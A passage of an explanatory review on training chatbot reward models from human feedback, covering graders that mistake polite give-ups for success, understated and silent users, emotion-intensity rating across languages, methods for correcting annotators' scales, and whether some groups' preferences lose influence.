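On its first night, each of those three runs had trained on one to three conversations in which the shopper politely gave up. In one, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper said "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the grader gave the conversation top marks. After training on such failures, the models mostly stopped buying anything. Counting each attempt only once in the nightly training reduced the collapses from three runs in five to two in five.

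The strict grader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then rates how favourable it is. On 2,622 recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the lenient grader. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59 per cent instead of 70. The improvement comes partly from the new labelling guide, which included an example almost identical to the shopper's farewell.

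Four of the five runs with the strict grader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60, the four had fallen to between 9 and 22. They trained on 10 to 13 per cent of their successful attempts, or about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 a day in runs with a perfect judge. A shortage of examples may explain the decline, but Kongsilp leaves the cause open because some runs with the early grader learned from even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks.

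Across 97 two-week runs, models that trained on a larger share of failed attempts tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation exaggerates the harm from bad examples, because a model that has already collapsed produces almost only failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a grader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3.

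Careful reading of feedback can't help when users don't know whether the model succeeded. Kongsilp also ran the strict grader on a customer-service benchmark, where simulated customers could not see whether the model had changed their booking or order. They sincerely thanked it for failures, which made up 80 per cent of the conversations it learned from. Over 30 days, the exam scores of the larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Training only on true successes also lowered its scores, but only to 13 per cent.

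### Misread or thrown away

A grader that accepts hedged remarks will sometimes score polite disappointment as approval, while one that counts only clear verdicts will discard sincere but understated praise. Ann might say "I guess that'll do" to let the chatbot down gently, while Ben might say it because he is really satisfied. Kongsilp's early grader would wrongly score Ann's remark as approval, and the strict grader would discard both remarks.

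A larger language model may not resolve the ambiguity. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the reactions for the strict grader had also written some of the difficult examples, yet it labelled about half of its own politely unhappy and sarcastic remarks as approval. The best current models may identify tone better, but even one that did so perfectly would need some information about the speaker.

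Discarding hedged remarks can shift influence between groups even if the grader reads every remaining remark correctly. Suppose blunt users give a clear verdict on 60 of every 100 answers they like, and understated users on 20. With equally many users in each group, 75 per cent of the accepted examples come from the blunt ones. If the understated users' clearest praise is "ok, that works", and the grader gives it half weight, the blunt users' share of the training weight rises to 60/70, or 86 per cent. A chatbot trained this way would mostly learn to please blunt users wherever the two groups like different answers.

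This calculation goes beyond what Kongsilp tested. The simulated users had different personas, but the study did not vary their culture or compare groups with different habits of expression. It also used very small models, and real customers may be more or less polite than the simulated ones. The experiments illustrate the dilemma but do not measure how large it is for any real population.

### Using a complaint to revise the answer

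A written complaint can also guide a revision. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) take a conversation in which a user was dissatisfied with an answer, show the chatbot the whole conversation, including the complaint, and tell it to improve. They then train the chatbot with direct preference optimisation, treating the new answer as preferred and the original as rejected.

The strength of the complaint matters little here, because "This is a bit long" and "this is absurdly long" each produce one pair, and both pairs count equally. Revisions are therefore fairer to Ben than sentiment scores, provided the system detects his complaint. In the dataset Wang and colleagues used, GPT-4 had found dissatisfaction in about 12 per cent of conversations and satisfaction in 5 per cent.

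Wording can still affect the revision. A chatbot that takes "a bit long" literally may cut one sentence when Ben wanted half the answer gone. No user checks whether the new answer is better, so the training would treat this inadequate revision as what Ben wanted. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of real user requests from 48.7 to 51.7, but this average can't show whether blunt and understated users benefited equally.

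*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combines user-guided revisions with a way to learn from requests that receive no feedback. A reward model scores possible answers using a description of the user drawn from earlier conversations, for example that the person likes statistics and concrete evidence. The description could help with understatement if it also recorded how each person expresses approval, since the system can't learn what Ben means by "not bad" from a list of his likes alone.

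### Users who say nothing

Users who say nothing leave even less to interpret than users who hedge. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to examine 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79 per cent of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failure was clearly visible in 12 per cent and partly visible in 9 per cent.

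Many of these users simply left, since 63 per cent of the conversations contained only one message from the user. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50 per cent. They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests, and failures fell from about 42 per cent to under 10 per cent. Most were still invisible, but this means little because the original users never saw the new answers and so could not have objected to them.

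People differ greatly in whether they speak up. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6 per cent of failures were invisible among the users least skilled at working with AI, compared with 22.1 per cent among highly skilled users, who more often push back and ask for changes. This means that about 14 in every 100 failures are visible among the least skilled users, and about 78 among the highly skilled. A reward learned from complaints would therefore be based on more than five times as many complaints from highly skilled users for the same number of failures, even if everyone who complained used equally strong words.

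### Reading intensity in other languages

Language models judge the strength of emotions less accurately in some languages than in others. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) collected short texts in 28 languages, and for ten of these, fluent speakers rated the intensity of emotions such as joy and anger from 0 to 3. *Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (Belay, Gete and colleagues, 2025) did the same for four more. Both papers tested a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. The table shows the correlation between the model's ratings and people's, where 1 would be perfect.

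| Language | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Russian | 0.62 |
| Spanish (Latin American) | 0.61 |
| German | 0.55 |
| Chinese | 0.49 |
| English | 0.48 |
| Hausa | 0.39 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.36 |
| Amharic | 0.31 |
| Somali | 0.26 |
| Oromo | 0.25 |
| Tigrinya | 0.22 |

The African languages all rank at the bottom, but the amount of available text can't fully explain the ranking, because English ranks below Russian and Spanish. The texts also came from different sources, such as a translated novel for Algerian Arabic and social media for English. Other models did better on the Ethiopian languages. With five examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.46 in Somali and 0.41 in Amharic, but only 0.29 in Tigrinya.

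A low correlation does not mean that the model underestimates how strongly people feel. If it halved every intensity rating in Tigrinya, the correlation would stay the same, but Tigrinya speakers would have half the influence on a reward based on those ratings. Random errors, by contrast, would make the reward less accurate without making it systematically smaller. Belay and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini mostly overestimated intensity. It often rated weak emotions as medium or strong, and detected emotions where people had found none. So a model that understands a language poorly could also exaggerate its speakers' mild remarks.

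Muted phrases can be hard for a model to interpret even when it knows all the words. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages from young people in Nairobi that mix Swahili, English and local slang. One phrase, "sawa tu", means "just okay" but can signal resignation or quiet frustration, and a conventional program might call it neutral. On messages whose sentiment two Kenyan annotators agreed on, the best models had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.90. A smaller model, LLaMA-3-8B, scored only 0.51 on negative messages. Stronger models therefore seem to remove much of the problem, at least where the annotators agree.

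### Is there a direct test?

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing languages directly. It tested whether a program could detect a user's dissatisfaction with a ChatGPT answer from their next message, using conversations in which users had themselves marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The table shows results for one method, which looks for unusual messages. The "Chance" column gives the average score for random guessing.

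| Language | Conversations | Chance | Next message alone | Next and previous messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 107 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 32.8 |
| Polish | 20 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Spanish | 6 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 30.6 |
| Japanese | 26 | 26.1 | 31.7 | 30.7 |

In English, comparing a message with the user's previous one helped a great deal to detect dissatisfaction, because dissatisfied users often changed their style. One followed a normal request with the single word "SHORTER". The comparison helped little in Polish and not at all in Japanese. In one Japanese conversation, a user told ChatGPT it was wrong and repeated the request, but had not marked the answer as dissatisfying. A grader like Peng and colleagues' would probably have recorded the user's message as an error correction.

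Saito and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may express dissatisfaction less explicitly, but they treat the comparison as exploratory. Their non-English samples are tiny, and they could not train the method on them as they had in English. Detecting dissatisfaction is also different from measuring its strength.

Neither these studies nor any others we found compare the rewards a system learns from remarks that equally satisfied people from different countries write in their own words. It is therefore unknown whether understated feedback from any particular nationality or language group counts for less, although the methods described here could have that effect.

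## Can differences between annotators' scales be measured and corrected?

Developers could undo the effects of muted or harsh scoring if they knew each annotator's slope and offset. Vignettes and calibration questions could help estimate these, but every annotator would have to answer them. Most proposals for reward models instead use scores, choices and response times, which annotators produce anyway, though one asks annotators to name a price.

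### Fitting a line for each annotator

Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), starts with a reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices. For each annotator, it finds the straight line that best converts the model's reward, r, into that person's scores:

score = a·r + b + random error

A line fitted to a few scores is unreliable, so PEBS moves each person's slope towards the average slope:

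slope used = ω·(own slope) + (1 − ω)·(average slope), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of people's true slopes, and V is the error variance of this person's estimated slope. V shrinks as the person gives more scores, so ω rises towards 1 and the person's own slope gets more weight. PEBS adjusts the offset in the same way, using a separate τ² and V.

In the PRISM dataset, Raj estimated τ² at 26.2 for slopes and 115.7 for offsets, with a typical random error of 23.5 points per score. Suppose, using invented figures, that Ben's own line has a slope of 4 and an offset of 50, that the average annotator has a slope of 10 and an offset of 60, and that the rewards of the outputs Ben scored have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After 20 scores, V is 23.5²/20 = 27.6 for both his slope and his offset. The weight on his own slope is 26.2/(26.2 + 27.6) = 0.49, so PEBS uses a slope of 0.49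 × 4 + 0.51 × 10 = 7.1.

| Scores from Ben | Weight on his own slope | Slope used | Weight on his own offset | Offset used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 8.7 | 0.56 | 54.4 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 7.1 | 0.81 | 51.9 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 50.5 |

Raj uses these lines to predict people's scores. To put Ben on a common scale, a developer would have to reverse this by dividing the gaps between his scores by his slope. Ben scored the best of the three chatbot answers 28 points above the worst, and he felt a difference of 7 units. Dividing by the average slope gives 2.8 units, and dividing by 7.1, his estimated slope after 20 scores, gives 4.0. The correction would therefore restore little more than a quarter of the missing difference. Moving estimates towards the average reduces errors overall but leaves people with unusual scales partly uncorrected. Raj warns that this would affect under-represented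 populations most if their members tend to give fewer ratings.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants by predicting scores not used to fit the lines. With one line for everyone, the typical error was 25.5 points out of 100. It fell to 23.7 with a separate line for each person and to 23.3 with PEBS, a reduction of 8.58 per cent from the single line. PEBS's reduction fell to 5.88 per cent when Raj held out whole conversations, while a rival method that sorts annotators into learned types achieved 8.13 per cent on that test. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28 per cent of annotators. Raj recommends using the average line for anyone with fewer than five ratings.

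Most of the gain came from offsets. Correcting only offsets reduced the error by 7.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent for correcting only slopes. The gain from offsets remained even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information, because it mostly comes from learning whether a person tends to give high or low scores.

PEBS is of limited use for the most common kind of reward model, which is trained on choices between two outputs, because that training already cancels offsets. Applying a positive slope doesn't change which output scores higher either. The model correctly predicted a person's preferred output in 68.34 per cent of pairs, both with a single line and with PEBS. The correction can help only where the size of a score or reward matters, for example when a developer averages scores from different people.

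Raj did find a benefit in one further training test. Training a chatbot on the uncorrected reward broke down once the chatbot had moved a certain distance from its original behaviour, while training on the corrected reward did not. But rescaling a reward can have the same effect as changing β, the setting that controls how strongly the reward changes the chatbot, so the benefit may not have come from the individual slopes.

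Slopes may matter more in other datasets. In PluriHarms, a set of 15,000 harm ratings from 100 people, correcting slopes or offsets alone made predictions worse, but correcting both reduced the error by 9.66 per cent.

Demographic traits were almost useless as a substitute for fitting a line to each annotator. Raj compared the PRISM slopes and offsets with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correcting for the number of tests, only the link between gender and offset remained, and gender explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. This fits the survey evidence that people in the same country differ more than countries do. The result doesn't rule out cultural differences, because the fitted lines contain random error that no trait could explain, and one region can include countries with different habits.

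A more basic problem is that someone who feels strongly but disagrees with the shared model can also have a slope near zero. Dividing this person's scores by that slope would make them enormous. This could be common, since Raj attributes most of the variation in PRISM slopes to differences in what people value rather than to noise in their ratings.

### Severe and lenient raters

Examiners have long had to deal with harsh and lenient markers. Many use a model that Linacre published in 1989, the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) writes as follows:

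ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a marker gives step k on the scale, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the step below. The candidate's ability is θ, the difficulty of the question is δ, and the marker's severity is λ. The threshold τ_k shows how hard it is to reach step k in general. (It has nothing to do with the τ² in PEBS.)

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same formula to ratings of AI-generated summaries, with θ as the quality of the summary and δ as the difficulty of scoring well on a particular aspect. If a summary has a quality of 1, and δ and τ_k are both zero, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 is about 4.5 (e^1.5) times as likely to give the higher of two neighbouring steps as the lower one. A rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either.

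Severity is roughly an offset with the sign reversed, and the standard model has no equivalent of a slope. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes later versions that add response styles or relax the assumption that all raters are equally consistent. Even these usually assume that a rater is equally severe on everything they rate and throughout the work, though severity can drift.

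Some researchers don't want the extra flexibility. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to ratings of hate speech, explains that in the Rasch tradition the data must fit the model, not the reverse. On this view, an annotator's unusually flat scale would be a sign that the measurement had gone wrong, and adding a slope would only hide the problem.

*VetScore* (2026) used a version with separate thresholds for each annotator to study how veterinary students and practitioners rated the potential harm of claims in answers to veterinary questions. Separate thresholds can represent something like a slope, because an annotator whose thresholds are far apart moves up a step only when the harm is much greater. The thresholds differed substantially, and the study concludes that the annotators used the scale differently but not inconsistently. This is encouraging because developers can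 correct systematic differences.

However, the study also interprets severity as sensitivity to potential harm, which could be an opinion rather than a scoring habit. A practitioner who rates every claim as riskier than the students do might know something they don't. The model assigns each claim a single level of harm, so it attributes any consistent disagreement about that level to the annotators' severity or thresholds, and the correction then removes the disagreement.

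### Scales of unknown shape

Straight-line and threshold models both assume something about the form of people's scales. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assume only that each reviewer gives better items higher scores. One reviewer's scale may be generous, another's compressed, and a third's may jump from 1 to 9 halfway up. Many researchers believed that only the order of each reviewer's scores is useful then. On that view, if two reviewers score one item each, there is no order to use, and the developer would have to guess which item is better.

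In the earlier example, Ana scores more generously than Carla, although both find the second of two answers slightly better. Each scores one answer, chosen at random.

| | Score for first answer | Score for second answer (the better one) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana scores the first, Carla the second | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| Carla scores the first, Ana the second | 60 | 75 | 15 |

Ana's answer always gets the higher score, so picking the higher-scored answer is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat guessing for every possible pair of scales. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, however many reviewers score each item.

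They then prove that a rule with some randomness can. It picks the answer with the higher score with this probability:

(1 + w) / 2, where w rises with the gap between the scores but stays below 1

If w is gap/(gap + 10), the rule picks the answer with the higher score 67 per cent of the time when the gap is 5 and 80 per cent of the time when it is 15. So it is right 33 per cent of the time with the first assignment and 80 per cent with the second, or 57 per cent on average. The rule works because the gap is larger when the generous reviewer scores the better answer. Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many items, where each reviewer scores two, and show that a similar rule beats every method that uses only the order of the scores.

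The advantage is small. In one simulation, the rule was right about 55 per cent of the time when one reviewer added a full point to scores that otherwise ran from 0 to 1. When both reviewers used the same scale, the rule was right about 62 per cent of the time, whereas picking the higher score would always have been right.

The theorem also requires all reviewers to agree on which items are better. Wang and Shah had careful work such as peer review in mind, and they note that in quick paid tasks, people's scores may not even match their own rankings. The result is more useful for showing that scores can have value without a common scale than for training reward models.

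Correcting for annotators' scales wrongly can be worse than not correcting for them. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who found that adjusting for reviewers' scales was "significantly harmful". Estimates of a reviewer's scale are poor when they are based on only a few scores.

### Consistency that depends on the annotator's traits

Developers who have only choices could estimate how consistently different kinds of people choose. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 model of annotators' scales, the multiplier on the shared reward, σ, depends on the annotator's traits:

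P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ·(r_A − r_B)))

σ = (a part fixed in advance) + γ₁·x₁ + γ₂·x₂ + …

Each x is a trait, such as being aged 55 to 64, and each γ is the estimated effect of that trait. The researchers fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM by alternately improving the rewards and the trait effects. The table shows some of the effects, each relative to a baseline group.

| Trait | Effect on σ |
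|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 |
| Aged 35–44 | +0.188 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 |
| Located in the United States | +0.158 |
| Male | +0.053 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 |
| Unsure whether they have used language models directly | −0.079 |

When two outputs differ in reward by 1, someone in the baseline groups with a σ of 1 would choose the higher-reward output 73 per cent of the time. An otherwise similar person aged 55 to 64 would choose it 78 per cent of the time.

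All these effects were statistically significant, but small effects can be significant in a large sample, so this result can be consistent with Raj's finding that traits explained almost nothing in the same dataset. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because the theory treats comparisons as independent even though each participant supplied about 28 on average.

The two studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues turned PRISM scores into choices by treating the higher-scored output as the preferred one. This removes any effect of a person's slope or offset as long as the two scores differ. Their σ therefore measures how well a group's preferences match the shared reward, not how mildly people score.

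The model also doesn't give reserved people more influence. When two outputs have equal rewards, a choice moves the rewards in proportion to the chooser's σ, so an annotator with half the σ of another has half the effect. This makes sense if a low σ comes from carelessness, because careless choices contain less information. But if a group has a low σ because it wants something different from the majority, the model reduces the influence of people who already disagree with the result. Liu and colleagues describe someone with a negative σ as non-expert or even adversarial, but such a person could also have the opposite taste.

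### How long people take to choose

People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Echenique and colleagues use decision times to estimate the average strength of preference from anonymous choices, even if each person makes only one choice.

Their method relies on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions. Evidence builds up from zero, drifting towards the preferred option at a rate v, the felt difference between the two options, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person decides when the evidence reaches a boundary, b, on either side. A cautious person has a high b and waits for more evidence. The two formulas are:

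probability of choosing the preferred option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

average time = (b / v)·tanh(bv)

| | Felt difference (v) | Caution (b) | Chooses preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference, hasty | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Weak preference, cautious | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Strong preference, cautious | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

The first two people's choices look the same, but the second person takes four times as long to choose. Response time can therefore separate strength of preference from consistency, which choices alone cannot. Echenique and colleagues convert each response time into an estimate of v, give it a plus or minus sign according to the choice, and average the results. They prove that this average approaches the true average felt difference as the number of choices grows.

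The proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious. The first and third people in the table feel equally strongly, but the third takes two and a half times as long, so a method that assumed equal caution could underestimate the strength of the third person's preference. Echenique and colleagues show that when caution varies, their estimate of b approaches the lowest value in the population, so everyone would be treated as if they were as hasty as the hastiest annotators. They suggest estimating b separately for each task, interface or demographic group, but people within a group can still differ.

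The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on 13,793 decisions by 98 people choosing between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between its estimates and the average of the participants' individual preferences was up to 0.998, compared with about 0.994 for a method that used only choices. The improvement is small, and comparing two long chatbot answers takes much longer than choosing between two rewards, partly because of reading time that has little to do with preference. The model can allow for a fixed delay or for the length of the texts.

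*ResponseRank* (2025) gives less encouraging evidence from a dataset of preferences between texts. Response time was only a weak sign of preference strength, even when the researchers allowed for differences in speed by comparing each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times. Annotators' own ratings of strength worked somewhat better, but agreement between annotators worked best. However, the researchers analysed response times using agreement as a stand-in for the unknown true strength. Since agreement can be high when nobody feels strongly, response time may be a better sign of individual feeling than this comparison suggests.

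### Asking what a better answer is worth

Annotators could also state the strength of their preferences in a unit they already share. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose asking annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one.

They begin by proving that no method that uses only choices can always identify the best chatbot. Suppose chatbot A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, chatbot B improves the wording of a letter, and the two are otherwise identical. One developer values the correction at 100 and the better wording at 1. Another, who works only with letters, values the correction at 1 and the better wording at 2. Both prefer A's medical answer and B's letter, so their choices are the same, but the first should pick A and the second should pick B. A method based only on their choices must recommend the same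 chatbot to both, so it will be wrong for one of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous choices from different people can hide the ranking by average utility. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that choices lose essential information even when there is only one person to satisfy. Repeating the choices wouldn't help, because they don't record how much better the chosen answer is. Almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over one with it, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements a similar difference in reward even though the second matters much more.

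With stated amounts, training can minimise the squared gap between the difference in reward and the amount, w:

loss = sum of (r_better − r_worse − w)²

An improvement worth $5 then counts as much as five improvements worth $1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, this always leads to the best chatbot, provided the amounts correctly reflect how much each improvement matters.

Five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgments. Stating an amount took them about 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing. The payments were hypothetical, and for some judgments they stated amounts relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money.

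In the most direct test, annotators compared two chatbots that differed in only three answers, and also said which chatbot they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred chatbot in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83 per cent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts was right 92 per cent of the time and training on choices 33 per cent. These figures may somewhat overstate the advantage of using amounts, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded one that had looked promising.

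They also trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the full dataset with each kind of feedback. The first four rows of the table show how often the trained chatbot favoured the answer annotators preferred. The last row shows how often it beat GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
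| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts hardly changed how many pairs the chatbot got right, but it got more right where the answers differed in substance and fewer where they differed in style. The method is meant to do this, since a factual error usually matters more than clumsy wording.

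One objection to measuring preferences in dollars is that a dollar is worth more to poor people. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is always worth the same to the person paying it, which is reasonable for small sums. Comparing people requires the stronger assumption that it is worth the same to everyone. In the Pell Grant example, 20 per cent of students gain 10 units from seeing information about financial aid, and 80 per cent lose 1 unit. Suppose the first group is poorer, and a dollar is worth 10 units to them but only 1 unit to the richer students. The poorer students would then pay only $1 to see the information, and the richer ones would pay $1 to avoid it. The average value placed on seeing it is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.60, so the chatbot would leave the information out, although students would gain 1.2 units on average from seeing it. Poverty reduces the weight given to these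 students' preferences, just as a low slope would.

Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this problem by treating the goal as satisfying one developer, not as combining the wishes of many people. They also divide each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This stops richer annotators from gaining influence by naming larger sums, but money then no longer provides a common scale. Like other ways of standardising within a person, it assumes that everyone's feelings vary equally. An annotator who would pay a few cents for any improvement gets the same influence as one who would pay many dollars, whether the first is poor or just doesn't care.

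## Are some groups' preferences under-weighted in practice?

A group can lose influence over a reward model in at least five ways, and mild expression causes only some of them.

| What happens | Can mild expression cause it? |
|---|---|
| Developers recruit few members of the group | No |
| Members' scores lie close together, so they move averages less | Yes |
| A grader discards members' hedged remarks | Yes |
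| Developers remove members as unreliable | Sometimes |
| Most other annotators want something else | No |

The remedies differ too. Stretching a group's scores does not help people who were never recruited, and recruiting more of them helps little if a grader then discards their remarks. The evidence on hedged remarks comes from simulated users and does not compare groups. There is more research on the other four, but little of it extends to training a reward model.

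### Who gets recruited

A group with few annotators has less influence than its share of users would justify. It is not under-weighted in the strict sense, because each of its annotators may count as much as any other.

Balanced recruitment is hard even for researchers who aim for it. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They tried to balance gender, politics, age and ethnicity but recruited too few conservatives, older adults and people from gender minorities. Dong and colleagues cite research suggesting that training on human feedback biases chatbots towards the views of Western, highly educated people, although most users live outside the United States.

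Developers can correct this kind of imbalance without knowing how anyone expresses approval, by recruiting more people from the under-represented group or counting each of its judgments more than once. Even when groups are equally large, though, they may not have equal influence.

### Harm ratings from thirty groups

Mishra and colleagues compared how groups of nearly equal size rated the harmfulness of AI-generated images. The raters covered all thirty combinations of two genders, five ethnic groups and three age groups. They scored each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and the researchers treated each group's most common score as its judgment. Five experts also used written guidelines to mark each image as safe or unsafe.

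Two measures compare a group's scores with the experts' judgments. The first checks whether higher scores go with greater severity. The share of images the experts consider unsafe should be higher among those the group scored 2 than among those it scored 1, and higher again among those it scored 3. The second measures how well the group separates worse cases from milder ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures.

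Suppose two groups rate 200 images, half of them unsafe, and each group gives each score to 40 images. The table gives invented figures for the share of unsafe images at each score.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Higher scores, greater severity | Separates worse from milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Group B | 10% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.65 |

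Group B's 0s and 4s are as informative as Group A's, but a 3 from Group B is a weaker sign of danger than a 1. This lowers Group B's score much more on the severity measure than on the separation measure.

Measured against the experts' ratings, the Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on severity but about as well as the others on separation. When Mishra and colleagues instead compared each group with the ratings of all the others, the Black groups scored lowest on both measures. The researchers suggest that the experts' guidelines may cover harms that members of historically marginalised groups notice and other raters overlook.

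Further differences appeared in a collection of 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important scored lower on severity when compared with the crowd. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined, perhaps because they knew the slang on the websites the comments came from.

None of these results show whether groups use the scale differently or have different views of harm. Both measures compare a group's final scores with other people's judgments, and neither captures how much harm the group's members perceived. If a group gives 3s to images that the experts call safe, its members may see a harm that the experts missed, or they may use 3 for things they consider trivial. Mishra and colleagues list both kinds of explanation for low results, along with misunderstood instructions and errors in the experts' or crowd's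 judgments.

The results do not look much like muted expression, though. Mishra and colleagues simulated raters who systematically marked many items too low. The separation measure fell because more safe and unsafe items tied, while the severity measure hardly changed. The Latinx and East Asian groups showed the reverse pattern.

The differences also depended on the kind of harm. The table gives the severity measure for each ethnic group, compared with the experts.

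| | Sexual images | Violent images | Biased images |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Latinx raters ranked last for sexual images but second for violent ones. A general habit in how they use the scale should have lowered their results in all three categories, so a different view of sexual images seems more likely. But response styles vary somewhat by subject, so scale use could still explain the difference.

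A stereotype of reserved raters would also fit the scores for individual images poorly. For one image, made from the request "stubbed toe nothing gory", the most common score was 4 among East Asian women, 3 among White women, and 2 among East Asian men, White men and Black raters of both genders.

Black raters agreed with each other more than with other groups (0.257 compared with 0.230 on a measure of agreement), so carelessness is unlikely to explain why their ratings differed from other people's. But a shared view and a shared way of using the scale would both raise agreement within the group. Anchoring vignettes could help separate the two, but the study didn't use any. It also didn't train a reward model, so it doesn't show that any group lost influence.

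### Training a model on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues did train models. They used a chatbot with no safety filtering to generate answers to prompts about gender. Each participant then rated five answers, using five-point scales to say how far they agreed that each was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotypically biased or helpful.

Black participants had 44 per cent higher odds than White participants of giving the answers a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had about 27 per cent higher odds than liberals. Men had 18 per cent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. These percentages are differences in odds, not in average scores.

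Black and conservative participants gave reliably higher ratings only for emotional awareness and sensitivity, and men gave lower ones only for toxicity and bias. A general habit of giving high or low ratings would probably have affected all five qualities, so these differences again look more like differences in judgment than in scale use, although the study had no vignettes to confirm this.

The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They repeated this with seven models and used another, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results.

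| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on liberals rather than conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on White rather than Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Trained on women rather than men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Models trained on ratings from the groups that had seen more emotional awareness in the answers therefore showed less of it. One possible reason is that generous raters accept weaker answers as good examples, so a model trained on their ratings learns to give weaker answers. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time but applies one standard of emotional awareness to every model. If Black raters see emotional awareness in answers that GPT-4o-mini scores low, they might prefer the model that it marked down.

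These results show that the choice of whose ratings to use can change the outcome by up to about five percentage points. They do not show that any group's preferences are under-weighted, because the researchers never pooled two groups' ratings and measured how much each group affected the result.

The rating scale also mattered. Training on five-point toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers merged the ratings into three steps and 0.198 when they merged them into two. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" reduces emphatic raters' advantage, but it also removes real differences in severity.

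The two-step version also left out every neutral rating, which can reduce the influence of groups that favour the middle of the scale. Suppose one group chooses "neutral" for 30 per cent of answers and an equally large group does so for 10 per cent. The first group would then supply only 70 of every 160 remaining ratings, or 44 per cent. Ali and colleagues did not test whether this happened to any of their groups.

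### Removing "unreliable" annotators

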